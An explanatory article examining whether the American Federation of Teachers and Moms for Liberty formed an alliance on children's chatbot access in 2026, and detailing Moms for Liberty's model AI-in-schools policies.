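# The American Federation of Teachers and Moms for Liberty on children's access to chatbots

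## Who are the two groups, and which chatbots are at issue?

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. Moms for Liberty is a conservative parents' organisation that started in Florida in 2021 and soon became one of the loudest opponents of teachers' unions. The two have fought over pandemic school closures, library books and school-board seats. But in March 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said they were "together" on children's access to chatbots, which are AI programs that converse in ordinary language (Jones, *Conservative group, teacher’s union team up on chatbots*, 2026).

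### The American Federation of Teachers

The AFT (2026) reported a record 1.875 million members when its convention closed in July 2026. Schoolteachers are the core, but the union also organises classroom assistants, university staff, nurses and government employees. Much of its recent growth has come from outside schools. Most of the 179 bargaining groups that joined in the previous year work in healthcare, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026).

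Weingarten, a former social studies teacher at a Brooklyn high school, has led the AFT since July 2008. The union has no term limits, and delegates elected her to a tenth two-year term in 2026. Only Albert Shanker, president from 1974 until his death in 1997, held the office longer. She speaks publicly for the union, but delegates vote on its formal resolutions, so her remarks alone do not set AFT policy.

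The union is aligned with the Democratic Party. In July 2024, it was the first union to endorse Kamala Harris for president. Education Week (2024) reported that the union's executive council met within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal and that the delegates ratified the choice unanimously. Politicians who addressed the union's 2026 convention included House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore.

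News reports about "the teachers' union" often concern a different body, the National Education Association (NEA). It has more than 2.8 million members, limits its officers' terms, and meets every year, while the AFT meets every two years. Its members rejected a merger with the AFT in 1998. Princess Moss, a former elementary music teacher from rural Virginia, won the NEA presidency in July 2026 with 50.3 percent of the delegates' votes (Sparks, *Music Teacher Princess Moss Will Lead the Nation's Largest Teachers' Union*, 2026). She was due to succeed Becky Pringle on 1 September (NEA, 2026). The positions that the NEA's state affiliates take on state legislation don't commit the national NEA or the AFT.

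### Moms for Liberty

Tina Descovich and Tiffany Justice, two former school-board members, founded Moms for Liberty on 1 January 2021 with Bridget Ziegler, a sitting board member who left the group soon afterwards. The year before, Descovich had lost her seat in Brevard County, Florida, to a challenger who campaigned against her opposition to mask mandates and teachers' pay rises. The group's stated purpose is to help parents "defend their parental rights at all levels of government". In practice, "parental rights" has meant parents' authority over what their children read and learn at school, and over what the school may keep from the family.

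Moms for Liberty is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that pays no federal income tax, may lobby and take some part in elections, and need not name its donors. In late 2021 Descovich said its annual budget was $300,000 and came from $50 memberships and T-shirt sales. By 2024 its revenue was $5.8 million. The Associated Press' *Moms for Liberty Wanted School Board Seats* (2026) lists the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the megadonor Richard Uihlein among the sources of that growth. Opponents call the group "astroturf", meaning that it poses as a grassroots movement but is a front for wealthy backers. Justice denied this. The donor list cannot settle the dispute because the law keeps it private.

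Moms for Liberty's size is also uncertain. The group claims over 130,000 members and more than 300 chapters, most of them covering a single county. Brookings, a think tank, estimated about 103,000 members in 278 chapters across 45 states by adding up the membership of the chapters' Facebook groups. That is close to the 115,000 the group reported in May 2023, though joining a Facebook group takes less commitment than paying union dues. Even if the claim of 130,000 is right, the AFT is about fourteen times as large.

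Moms for Liberty became known through school-board elections. According to Swenson (2023), in *Far-right group Moms for Liberty poised to clash with teachers unions*, slightly more than half of the 500 candidates it endorsed in 2022 won, but fewer than a third of its nearly 30 candidates in Wisconsin won the next spring. The group helped candidates more with training and contacts than with money. One Florida candidate, for example, received an endorsement and $250.

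After the November 2023 elections, each side published a figure that favoured it. Justice told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that 50 Moms for Liberty candidates had won, bringing the two-year total to 365. The AFT's magazine column, *Where We Stand*, reported that 75 percent of candidates publicly backed by Moms for Liberty or the 1776 Project PAC, another conservative committee, had lost. Justice's figure leaves out the defeats, and the union's combines the candidates of two organisations. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, found that nearly 60 percent of 198 endorsed candidates in contested races had lost by that December. That is a worse record than in 2022, but considerably better than the union's figure suggested.

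The group regained influence through national politics. WHYY's *Moms for Liberty fully embraces Trump and widens role in national politics* (2024) reports that Donald Trump and four other Republican presidential candidates spoke at the group's 2023 summit, and that in 2024 Justice urged members to "fight like a mother" against the Democratic ticket. By April 2026 Descovich, now chief executive, said she had visited the White House about a dozen times since Trump's return. On one visit she sat beside the heads of Google and IBM to discuss AI and education. She also told the Associated Press that she had given the Justice Department more than 250 complaints, after tipping off agencies that investigate schools over transgender pupils' use of bathrooms and place on sports teams. Rick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the group now fills a role in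 Washington that the National PTA, the long-established parent-teacher association, often held.

### How they became enemies

The quarrel began over school closures. In the Washington Examiner's *Parent activists hail grassroots organization to counter teachers union influence* (July 2022), Justice said the unions "kept schools locked down" and made "wild demands" before they would reopen them. The founders told Florida Bulldog (2023) that their work had begun "when teachers' unions locked students out of schools". In spring 2023, Republicans in Congress called Weingarten to answer accusations that the AFT had conspired with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to keep schools shut.

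By then the fight had moved to what schools taught. In June 2021 the chapter in Williamson County, Tennessee, complained to the state about lessons that featured Martin Luther King Jr. and Ruby Bridges, who integrated a white school in New Orleans at age six. It argued that the lessons broke a new law against teaching critical race theory, an academic account of racism as a feature of institutions. The state rejected the complaint on procedural grounds. That November the group's New Hampshire chapter offered $500 to the first person who caught a teacher breaking a similar law. Chapters in Florida tried to get books with sexual or LGBTQ themes removed from school libraries, and the organisation campaigned for the state law that critics call "Don't Say Gay", which restricts lessons on sexual orientation and gender identity.

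Moms for Liberty used harsh language about teachers and their unions. According to NBC News, the group called the unions an "education mafia" and used the word "groomers" for educators who offered children LGBTQ-themed books. A groomer is ordinarily an adult who prepares a child for sexual abuse, so calling a teacher one accuses them of something close to a crime. Descovich dismisses complaints about the group's tone and says its members are "joyful warriors". In April 2023, just after an NEA affiliate in Pennsylvania held a training session on "combatting" Moms for Liberty, Justice told Mitchell (2023), for *‘They Should Be Worried’*, that teachers' unions were "the biggest enemy of public education".

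Weingarten responded with attacks of her own. In July 2022 the AFT met in Boston on the same weekend that Moms for Liberty held its first national summit in Tampa. In a passage of her speech there, quoted in Education Week's *AFT Head Randi Weingarten to Conservatives* (2022), she denounced "sleazy lies about 'grooming'" and blamed Fox News and Republican officials for spreading them, but did not mention Moms for Liberty. In March 2023 she announced a telephone hotline for reporting book bans and limits on classroom discussion (Education Week, 2023). That July she called Moms for Liberty, Trump and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, "fear mongers", "bullies" and "extremists", according to *AFT Head Wants to Show She's Focused on Solutions to K-12's Challenges* (Stanford, 2023).

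The AFT's harshest language about Moms for Liberty came after the November 2023 elections, in a joint statement by a coalition of liberal groups. MomsRising's *On Tuesday, Voters Rejected Moms for Liberty and Its Agenda* refers to "rightwing hate groups like Moms for Liberty", and the AFT also issued it as a press release on 9 November. The phrase "hate groups" is the coalition's. In her own contribution, Weingarten referred only to "extremists".

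Some of Weingarten's remarks were more conciliatory. On the day of her "extremists" speech, she told reporters she was glad that Moms for Liberty supported evidence-based reading instruction, which includes explicitly teaching how letters stand for sounds. In April 2025 the Supreme Court heard a case about parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with LGBTQ storybooks. Fox News' *It's a ‘failure of all of us’* reports that Weingarten said such disputes belonged at the local level and that she would not read the books to children herself. Three months later, she told Sparks (2025) in the interview *AFT’s Randi Weingarten on Kids’ Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives* that she was trying to reach "people who don't normally want to listen". None of these remarks was an overture to Moms for Liberty. In the same interview she appealed to teachers of every persuasion who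 did not want Trump to undermine public education, and earlier that year Justice had attended the ceremony where he signed the order to dismantle the Education Department.

### Three kinds of chatbot

Technology played little part in these disputes. When Weingarten raised it in her 2023 speech, she criticized the social media companies, which few conservative parents would have defended. Chatbots were a newer subject. The word covers at least three kinds of product, and people who agree about one may well disagree about another.

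A general-purpose chatbot converses on any subject. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which children use for homework, for advice and to pass the time. OpenAI's terms in 2025 set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Other companies set different age limits, and Anthropic limited its chatbot, Claude, to adults.

A companion chatbot simulates a personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. On Character.AI, for example, users talk with invented characters, which they can also design. The company accepted American users aged 13 and over, but in November 2025 it barred everyone under 18 from open-ended conversation with the characters, the feature that makes Character.AI a companion chatbot. Legal definitions of companion chatbots vary, and ChatGPT can also act as a friend when a user wants one.

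Student-facing AI is AI that students use themselves, as opposed to AI that teachers use to plan lessons or write tests. Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, is a tutor designed to lead students to an answer by asking questions. It had no simple age threshold in 2025. Khan Academy sold subscriptions to adults, and children under 18 got access through a parent or a school. The AFT relies on the distinction between tools for students and tools for teachers. It opened an academy in 2025 to train teachers in AI, and less than a year later Weingarten called for restrictions on the tools that students use, as Sparks (2026) reported.

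The three kinds are more reliable as descriptions of uses than of programs. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, lists ChatGPT and Google's Gemini alongside Khanmigo and the reading program Amira as examples of AI in schools. A pupil may therefore use the same chatbot in class, with a teacher supervising, and at night on a phone.

This debate overlaps with two older ones, about ed tech and social media. Ed tech means the devices and software that schools use for teaching, with or without AI. Schools spent billions of dollars on laptops, tablets and learning apps, and a growing number of parents and teachers now want to cut back, as Fortune (2026) reported. Unlike a school laptop, a chatbot composes each reply on the spot, so no teacher or publisher has seen the words before the child does. Social media shows a child what other people have posted, while a chatbot answers the child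 in private with replies that no person wrote.

Parents view different technologies differently. In a survey by the National Parents Union, an advocacy group, three-quarters of parents wanted schools to set daily limits on screen time, and the same share thought their own schools used computers and tablets about the right amount. Parents were more likely to see harm than benefit in social media, but more likely to see benefit than harm in the internet, Education Week (2026) reported. Support for limits on "screens" is therefore weak evidence of what parents want done about chatbots. Party is also a poor guide to views on technology for children. Joe Biden's administration encouraged schools to explore AI to lighten teachers' workloads, and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has defended technology as potentially "a force for good in children's lives" while asking for strong guardrails,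 according to Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026).

Any minimum age depends on age verification, the method a service uses to determine whether a user is old enough, such as an identity check or an estimate from a photograph. Whether a state can require such checks may depend on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject.

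## What was announced in March 2026?

Weingarten made her remark about Moms for Liberty on 19 March 2026 in Washington, at an event held by the news company Semafor and the polling firm Gallup. The event marked the new World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries by how people rate their own lives, based on Gallup survey data. On 20 March Semafor ran a short article by its technology reporter, Rachyl Jones, with a headline in which the two groups "team up on chatbots". The claim of an alliance rests largely on that article, which contains no announcement by either organisation.

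### The remark and its setting

The 2026 World Happiness Report dealt with social media and wellbeing, and with how differently young people have fared across countries. In *The State of Happiness in 2026* (2026), its notice for the live broadcast, Semafor promised a discussion of "solutions that prioritize connection over distraction". Chatbots were not the advertised subject. Semafor's *Inside the 2026 World Happiness Rankings* (2026) lists Weingarten, the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy, several ambassadors, and staff from Snap, Pinterest and Roblox among the speakers, but nobody from Moms for Liberty.

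According to Jones, Weingarten told the audience that the two groups "haven't gotten along on almost anything". She said, "We're together on this because we're seeing what is happening to our kids", and described the contest as "us against [the] money". Jones inserted the bracketed word.

The word "chatbot" does not appear in the quotation. Jones supplied the subject in her opening sentence, where she wrote that children's access to chatbots was "uniting even the unlikeliest of groups". She knew the context of the conversation, and there is no particular reason to think she got it wrong. But the event was about social media and young people, so "this" could have covered more than chatbots.

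The "money" is presumably that of the technology companies, but the AFT also works with such companies. The day before, high-school teachers had attended a training session of the National Academy for AI Instruction at the headquarters of the AFT's New York City affiliate. Education Week noted that the academy, a partnership between the AFT and major AI developers, aims to train 400,000 teachers to use AI in the classroom. Weingarten was describing a fight over what companies may offer to children, and she did not announce a break with them.

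Jones's wording is also stronger than Weingarten's. "Team up" implies joint work, and Jones writes in the article's first paragraph that Moms for Liberty "has aligned" with the union, although the only person Jones quotes on the subject is Weingarten, the union's president. Weingarten's word, "together," implies only that the two groups hold the same view, whether or not they have ever spoken. Weingarten also has no authority to state the position of Moms for Liberty.

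Jones quotes one other speaker, Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, who described a standoff between the House and the Senate over online safety. House members want insight into companies' algorithms, and senators want control over how companies build them. Applied to a chatbot, the House's approach might require a company to disclose that it had trained the program to prolong conversations, while the Senate's might forbid that training. Cammack joked that in the House "the other party is the opposition, but the Senate is the enemy". She said it would take "a tremendous amount of work" before the two chambers could even "get in the room and hash out the differences".

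That is a problem for anyone hoping that an alliance of left and right will produce a law. Such an alliance can reassure legislators that they will not anger their own voters, which helps when the parties are deadlocked, but much less when the two chambers want different kinds of law. Weingarten does not favour either kind in the remarks quoted.

### What the article leaves open

The article is four short paragraphs long. It does not name a bill or joint document, list any demands, or quote Descovich or anyone else at Moms for Liberty. Jones does not say whether she asked the group for comment.

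The lack of demands is the most serious gap. A parents' group and a teachers' union could easily agree that a 12-year-old should not have an AI girlfriend and still disagree about using ChatGPT for homework. They might agree on which products are dangerous but disagree on the remedy, since a legal minimum age leaves the final decision to lawmakers and a parental consent rule leaves it to parents. Weingarten's remark is compatible with any of these positions.

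Moms for Liberty responded by reproducing the Semafor text on its own website without comment, including the sentence that describes the group as "trying to get race and LGBTQ themes out of schools". This makes it hard to believe that the organisation was unaware of the claim or embarrassed by it. Given its hostility to teachers' unions, it had good reason to object if it thought the union's president had misrepresented it, and it could easily have done so there.

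But the repost shows at most tacit consent to the article's headline. Advocacy groups often collect coverage of themselves, and a story about an unlikely alliance makes both partners look good. The repost does not confirm that Descovich and Weingarten had spoken, that anyone at Moms for Liberty had approved the remark beforehand, or that the two groups wanted the same rules.

NBC News, as quoted in The Week's *How might the tech backlash change American education?*, reported that conservative parents and liberal teachers' unions had "become unlikely allies" in fighting technology in schools. The report concerned the laptops and learning software that schools hand out, not chatbots, and it described much broader groups than Moms for Liberty and the AFT. It makes Weingarten's remark more plausible because it suggests that the old hostilities had softened over technology, but it is not a second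 source for an agreement about chatbots.

### Opinion, parallel action and agreement

"Alliance" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence. The groups may share an opinion, which public statements from each are enough to establish. They may act in parallel, each working separately towards a similar end through its own plans, lobbying or advice to members. Or they may have a formal agreement, which requires something they deliberately did together, such as a signed letter, a common list of demands or a campaign under both names.

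The evidence that the two groups agree in general terms is fairly good. On 6 April, less than three weeks after Weingarten's remark, the Associated Press published an interview with Descovich about her group's work in Washington. The reporter described AI in the classroom as the organisation's "latest concern", which it sees as a threat to parents' control over education. Descovich had asked at a White House meeting for guardrails to ensure that people, not algorithms, guide teaching. Weingarten used the same word in May, when she warned of "real dangers to our safety, privacy, climate" without "strong guardrails" (Local News Matters, 2026).

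Both leaders think that AI poses risks to children and that somebody should limit it. But people can call for "guardrails" without committing to much, and Descovich's reported concern was with AI in lessons, while Jones's article was about children's access to chatbots generally. Weingarten had also found common ground with Moms for Liberty on reading instruction in 2023, when she told reporters she hoped "some of those people actually heard what I said", according to Education Week. The hostilities continued despite that agreement.

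Both groups have also acted on AI, though their efforts do not clearly have the same aim. On 27 May, Weingarten presented an AFT plan that would, among other things, keep companion chatbots from anyone under 16. Moms for Liberty has an Artificial Intelligence Education Initiative, a set of resources for parents, lawmakers and educators. It also signed the AI Education Pledge as part of the First Lady's White House task force on AI education. The pledge commits the group to help parents "support innovation in AI education" while making sure that children are protected.

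Moms for Liberty was also working alongside an administration that promotes AI in schools. Descovich attended Melania Trump's technology summit in Washington the week after Weingarten's remark. At a White House event that month, the first lady described a future AI teacher named Plato that would be "always patient, always available", Education Week reported. Though not an endorsement of robot teachers, Descovich's attendance at the summit does show that the group usually sought influence through the White House rather than through a coalition with a union that had endorsed Kamala Harris.

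Descovich told the Associated Press that Moms for Liberty had not begun to lobby for particular federal bills and would do so the following year. In the spring of 2026, then, the group was apparently not lobbying for any federal chatbot bill, with or without the AFT. Its AI announcement at its national summit in October was on a different subject. *School Boards Put On Notice* (2026) presented the group's own AI program, which monitors school board agendas.

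A case in Iowa comes closer to cooperation. An NEA affiliate supported a bill to limit digital instruction in elementary schools, sponsored by a Republican legislator who was a founding member of a Moms for Liberty chapter. But the union was not the AFT, the sponsor was acting as a legislator and not for Moms for Liberty, and the bill was about screen time, not chatbots.

There is no evidence so far of a formal agreement. Four web searches and two news searches that named both groups found no joint letter, event or campaign from March to December 2026. The searches did not cover the groups' own press archives, testimony in state legislatures, or the list of organisations supporting the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban companion chatbots for people under 18. A joint document could therefore exist, but it would have to have attracted almost no attention, which would be odd because agreement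 between these enemies is newsworthy.

The two groups could have signed several public documents together in 2026. The most telling is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Weingarten's remark. Its signatories demand that companies be barred from exploiting children through emotional attachment to an AI. They also want chatbots tested before release for harms including increased suicidal thinking, and they want criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. The AFT signed as an organisation, and Weingarten signed in her own name. Other signatories include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Neither Moms for Liberty nor Descovich was on the list as of 12 May.

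By signing the declaration, the AFT showed that it was willing to endorse a text alongside prominent conservatives. The demands and the names of the signatories are public. It is less clear why Moms for Liberty did not sign. The organisers may never have asked it, or it may have objected to a part of the text that doesn't concern children. The declaration also calls, for example, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

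The AFT and Moms for Liberty are both missing from two narrower documents. In Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), about 120 organisations called on 16 April for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI in schools, from preschool to the end of high school. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026) collects endorsements from 19 organisations for a bill by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz that would require parental consent and default safeguards for children. The endorsers include several conservative family groups, such as the American Principles Project and the legislative arm of Concerned Women for America. Groups decline to sign things for many reasons, including a lack of time, so a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. But two organisations with a joint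 campaign on chatbots would have had good reason to appear together on at least one such list.

By August, Descovich was attacking the unions again. "The teachers unions are the reason public education is failing in America," she told Rodriguez (2026) in an interview for *Teachers Unions Have Become the Democratic Party's 'Money Laundering Scheme'*. The article names both the AFT and the NEA among her targets. She accused the unions of trying to turn children into "radical activists" and welcomed a bill to repeal the NEA's congressional charter as "Step One". The article does not mention chatbots. Her remarks don't contradict Weingarten's claim, because people can agree with an opponent about one danger to children and still want that opponent out of public life. However, the remarks do make an unpublished agreement between the two leaders less likely.

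## What does Moms for Liberty want done about AI and children?

Moms for Liberty accepts AI in schools if parents control it. The group wants schools to get a parent's written permission before a child uses an AI tool, teachers to keep teaching the core lessons and setting final grades, and no one to sell the child's data. It has put these demands into model texts for legislatures and school boards. It has written much less about the chatbots children use at home and has not proposed a minimum age for using them.

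### Descovich at the White House

In April 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an Artificial Intelligence Education Task Force to promote AI in schools. Descovich addressed it that December. (The group's website dates her *AI In Education Task Force Meeting Remarks* to 11 December 2026, evidently a mistake for 2025, since she wrote about the meeting in February 2026.) She was enthusiastic about some uses of AI, such as giving children easy access to historical documents, and she agreed with the administration that the United States must lead the world in AI.

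She argued mainly by analogy with smartphones and social media. Parents had let children have both before anyone understood the damage, she said, and AI "can and will be exponentially more harmful". She therefore wanted AI "treated like a drug". Companies would have to prove that their AI products for children were safe and effective, disclose the side effects and long-term risks, and pay for research on how AI affects children's development. Two months later, in an opinion article for The Daily Signal, *Artificial Intelligence Is Here for Your Children*, Descovich (2026) wrote that governments should set the "clinical trial and licensure requirements".

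Taken literally, this proposal is demanding. Drug regulators decide which medicines may go on sale, and patients and doctors choose only among those. But Descovich applied the requirement to products "targeted to children", and a company could argue that a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is not targeted to them. She did not say which agency would issue the licences or what a trial would have to measure.

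Her other demands were more conventional. She wanted platforms to have procedures for users in crisis and to limit addictive design, and she wanted parents to be able to control both a child's access and the algorithm. She also called for the law to recognise that minors cannot consent to the collection of their data, for penalties for companies that break the rules, and for local communities to decide which AI tools their schools use.

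After the meeting, Moms for Liberty signed the White House's AI Education Pledge. Peter Greene, a retired English teacher who blogs as Curmudgucation, quotes from the pledge in *The AI Task Force and Moms For Liberty* (2026). Signatories promise to provide resources over four years that "foster early interest in AI technology" and help train parents and teachers. These resources can be money, teaching materials, technology or advice. The passages Greene quotes don't mention parental consent. The commitment to uphold parental rights comes from the group's own account of what it signed.

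In signing the pledge, Moms for Liberty joined Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had signed it the previous summer. The companies' involvement made some defenders of parental rights suspicious. In *AI Is the Latest Threat to Parental Rights in Education*, written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology law, argued that both the companies' pledge and the AFT's training partnership continued the "corporate and political capture" of classrooms. But the pledge let signatories choose what to provide, and Moms for Liberty chose to provide a set of texts for restricting AI.

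### What schools would have to do

The group published those texts in the week of 12 February 2026 as its Artificial Intelligence Education Initiative. They include a model state law, a model school-board policy, a pledge for parents to sign, a proclamation for boards to adopt and a two-minute speech for parents to read out at board meetings.

Moms for Liberty's school-board policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, is the most detailed of the texts. Its central rule is that a school may not "require or permit" a student to use AI in lessons or school activities without written, opt-in consent from a parent. A parent could withdraw consent at any time, for a whole tool or a single assignment. The school could not then mark the student down or deny them core instruction, so in practice teachers would need an AI-free version of each AI-based lesson.

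The policy defines AI as any software that performs "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", including predictive analytics and processing ordinary language. This covers chatbots, but also translation software, many spelling and grammar checkers, and reading programs that adjust their difficulty to the child. A district that applied the definition literally would need signatures for software its students have used for years.

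Under the Moms for Liberty policy, the district would have to tell parents once a year which AI tools it had approved, who supplied them, what kinds of data they collected and what they were for. The Oklahoma Legislature's *OK SB 1734* (2026) contains a very similar annual notice, though there is no evidence that Moms for Liberty was involved in it. The important difference is that the Oklahoma text lets a parent opt a child out of student-facing AI, while the Moms for Liberty policy bars the child from using it until a parent opts in. Many parents never return school forms, and their children would use the AI under the Oklahoma text but not under the group's policy.

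The model state law has the same consent rule. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *You Can't Stop AI In Schools*, the law would also stop AI from replacing teachers in their core role of instructing students and grading final assignments, and prohibit systems that profile students by their political, religious or personal values. A school that broke the law could lose funding and face legal action. The board policy has no comparable penalty, but it makes the superintendent responsible for compliance and requires districts to bind their vendors by contract.

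The board policy would require schools to collect only the minimum student data needed for an approved educational purpose, and to delete it when they no longer needed it. The data would belong to the student and parent, and nobody could sell or license it or use it for advertising. Facial recognition, voiceprints and software that analyses emotions would each require separate written consent in each case. Greene, usually a critic of Moms for Liberty, thought the group understood the threat to children's data "far better than plenty of other folks".

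The grading rules allow more use of AI. A certified teacher must assign the final grade, but a program could mark work along the way with "meaningful human review". Greene objected that AI "should assign no grades at all". Students could not use generative AI on graded work unless the teacher had authorised it for a defined purpose.

The policy would require a certified teacher to review and approve all "AI-generated instructional content" before students saw it. A teacher can do that with a worksheet, but not with a tutoring chatbot's live replies. Read strictly, the requirement rules out live chatbots in lessons, even for children whose parents have signed the form. The drafters probably had prepared materials in mind, since the same policy lets teachers authorise students to use generative AI and allows AI as a supplement under "direct teacher supervision". A school board that adopted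 the text unchanged would have to decide whether a tool like Khanmigo was still allowed in its classrooms.

Greene complained more broadly that Moms for Liberty had left teachers "out of the equation", perhaps because it could not reconcile any regard for them with its hatred of their unions. He made a similar complaint about the task force, which that December had heard from Descovich, an Ohio education official and the head of an AI company, but from nobody who worked in a classroom. The criticism is only partly fair to the model policy, as Greene acknowledged. Teachers would supervise the AI, approve its materials and decide when students could use it for graded work. Descovich described the proclamation as "representing teachers" because it opposes replacing them. But teachers would have no say in which tools the district buys, because the superintendent would approve those, and the policy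 does not let a teacher refuse to use one.

Even so, Greene called the texts "a more blunt defense of actual human teaching" than anything the administration had offered, and he hoped they signaled a split between Moms for Liberty and the White House. The two did differ in emphasis, since the administration wanted early exposure to AI and the group wanted parents' permission first. But Descovich had told the task force that she was "thrilled" to support the president's order, and the group's texts would not prevent a district from using AI widely once parents had agreed.

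### Mental health and social-emotional learning

Moms for Liberty most strongly opposes AI that deals with children's feelings. At the launch, it set out principles that rule out AI for mental health services, psychological profiling and social-emotional learning. Social-emotional learning teaches children to manage their emotions and get along with other people, and many conservative parents see it as a way to promote political views. In an opinion article, Descovich calls for an outright ban on AI in mental health services and social-emotional learning, arguing that counselling by an algorithm could make a struggling child worse.

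The model board policy is milder. It would stop a district from using AI for "psychological, emotional, or behavioral assessments" without explicit parental consent, but it does not mention counselling, mental health services or social-emotional learning. A board could therefore adopt the policy word for word and still offer a counselling chatbot to any student whose parents agreed. The omission may be an oversight, but it matters because a policy, unlike a statement of principles, would bind the district.

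The flat ban does appear in Moms for Liberty's *Sample Speech for School Board*, in which the parent asks the board to adopt the proclamation. A local chapter made this request in Pitt County, North Carolina, on 2 March 2026. According to the news report *Group advocates for new AI guidelines for schools*, the chapter's chairwoman spoke during public comment, largely in the script's words, and the board took no action. The district's existing AI guidelines, from 2024, allow AI to help with grading and feedback. The proclamation would not have changed them, since Descovich herself says it "isn't binding".

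The parents' pledge has no legal force either. Greene describes it as the group's usual affirmation of parents' fundamental rights, applied to AI. Moms for Liberty's *Parents First in AI*, a March statement welcoming the White House's new AI framework, said that "thousands" had signed the group's Safety in AI Education pledge. Thousands of signatures would be useful in lobbying, but they are a small share of the group's claimed membership.

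### Chatbots at home

The initiative barely addresses children's access to chatbots, the supposed subject of Weingarten's remark in March. The model board policy has no clause on AI at home, companion chatbots or age, so a 17-year-old would need the same written permission as a six-year-old. Neither Greene nor the Daily Caller News Foundation mentions any such clause in the model state law. North Carolina's guidance to schools, by contrast, advises against direct interaction with chatbots in elementary school.

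The omission is surprising because companion chatbots clearly worry Descovich. She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that parents had come to the group about children "as young as 10 and 11" who had encountered AI companions on school laptops, and that the companions were forming "emotional and sexual relationships" with them. The article does not name a school or a product, so readers cannot check the claim. Even if it is accurate, the model policy would do little to help. Its consent rule applies to AI used in instruction or school-sponsored activities, so it would not cover a companion that a child finds through a web browser. The superintendent would have to approve the tools the district uses, but the policy does not require the district to block others.

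Descovich's demands on platforms are more relevant, because crisis procedures, parental controls and limits on addictive design could all apply to a chatbot on a child's phone. She makes these demands in her speech and article, but the group has not published a model bill that would impose them on companies. She tells parents that their child will meet AI "at home and in school", but that "you get to define the relationship". A parent could read that as a reason to forbid companion chatbots or as permission to allow them.

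Descovich did not mention the GUARD Act, a prominent bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, in her task-force remarks or her February article. The day before the date on those remarks, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced seven more cosponsors for the bill, from both parties, in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). A web search found no endorsement of the bill by Moms for Liberty, but the search did not cover the sponsors' own lists of supporters.

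It is harder to explain on principle why the group is not among the endorsers of the CHATBOT Act, the Cruz–Schatz bill. The bill relies on parental consent, and the American Principles Project praised it in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection for helping parents "direct their kids' online experience", a goal consistent with Descovich's views. The most likely explanation is the one she gave the Associated Press in April, that the group would not lobby for particular federal bills until the following year. The group is not known to have endorsed any other chatbot bill.

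### How far should a parent's consent go?

The programme rests on the principle that government should equip parents to make decisions, not make the decisions for them. Descovich thought Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, expressed this best in his speech at the First Lady's March summit, which she quotes in Moms for Liberty's *Putting Children First in the Age of AI*. Ferguson warned against rules that put "government bureaucrats in the place of mothers and fathers" and said parents should make "the best choices for their unique children" with the government's help.

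This argument is strongest in schools. A public school is part of the government, and a child has little choice about using the software a teacher assigns. Notice and consent give the family a power it would otherwise lack. The parts of the programme also depend on each other, because a parent cannot meaningfully consent without knowing what a tool does, and that knowledge is of little use if the parent cannot refuse.

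The principle is harder to apply at home. Suppose the mother of a lonely 14-year-old looks into companion chatbots, sets a time limit and lets her son talk to one every evening. Others think it will harm him. Under Ferguson's principle the decision is hers, and the GUARD Act would take it away. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects to this in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). It accuses the bill's sponsors of "cutting parents out of the equation" and argues that companions can benefit minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The case for overruling the mother is that she cannot follow her son's private conversations, and that he will be the one harmed if she is wrong.

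Moms for Liberty would not always take the mother's side. Descovich wants to ban AI in mental health services, and her article makes no exception for parents who consent, so the ban would cover the son's companion if it worked as a therapist. The mother also could not choose the companion if regulators had refused it a licence. She would lose the option under either rule, even if, as a defender of the group might answer, both rules restrain companies and leave parents alone.

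Moms for Liberty has accepted limits on parental consent on another issue. Its list of policies includes both parental rights and "Help Not Harm", a campaign for state laws against gender-transition procedures for minors. Such laws apply even when the parents and the doctor agree to the procedure. The group justifies its position by describing the procedures as "experimental and irreversible". So it believes that parents should decide unless the harm is grave enough, in which case the state may decide for them.

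Moms for Liberty has not said publicly whether it would support or oppose a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Either position could fit its principles, depending on whether it considers the chatbots harmful enough to warrant a ban. Descovich's language suggests that it might. She has warned that ignorance of AI could lead children into the "deepest, darkest psychological abyss humanity has ever encountered", and parental consent seems a weak safeguard against harm that severe. Yet the remedies in the model policy are mostly notice and consent.

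### The group's own AI

Moms for Liberty is willing to use AI for its own purposes. At its national summit on 9 October 2026, Descovich announced M4L AWARE, short for "Agenda Watch, Alert, Respond, Engage". Moms for Liberty says the program monitors school-board agendas in more than 13,000 districts and alerts members to topics and upcoming votes. That is roughly every school district in the country, far more than the group's local chapters could follow by hand.

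The program does not conflict with the group's rules for schools, because it reads public documents for adults and does not talk with children or collect their data. It also fits the group's belief that parents need information in time to act on it. For example, the group's members will now get notice before a board votes on classroom AI, and they already have a model policy and a two-minute speech to bring to the meeting.

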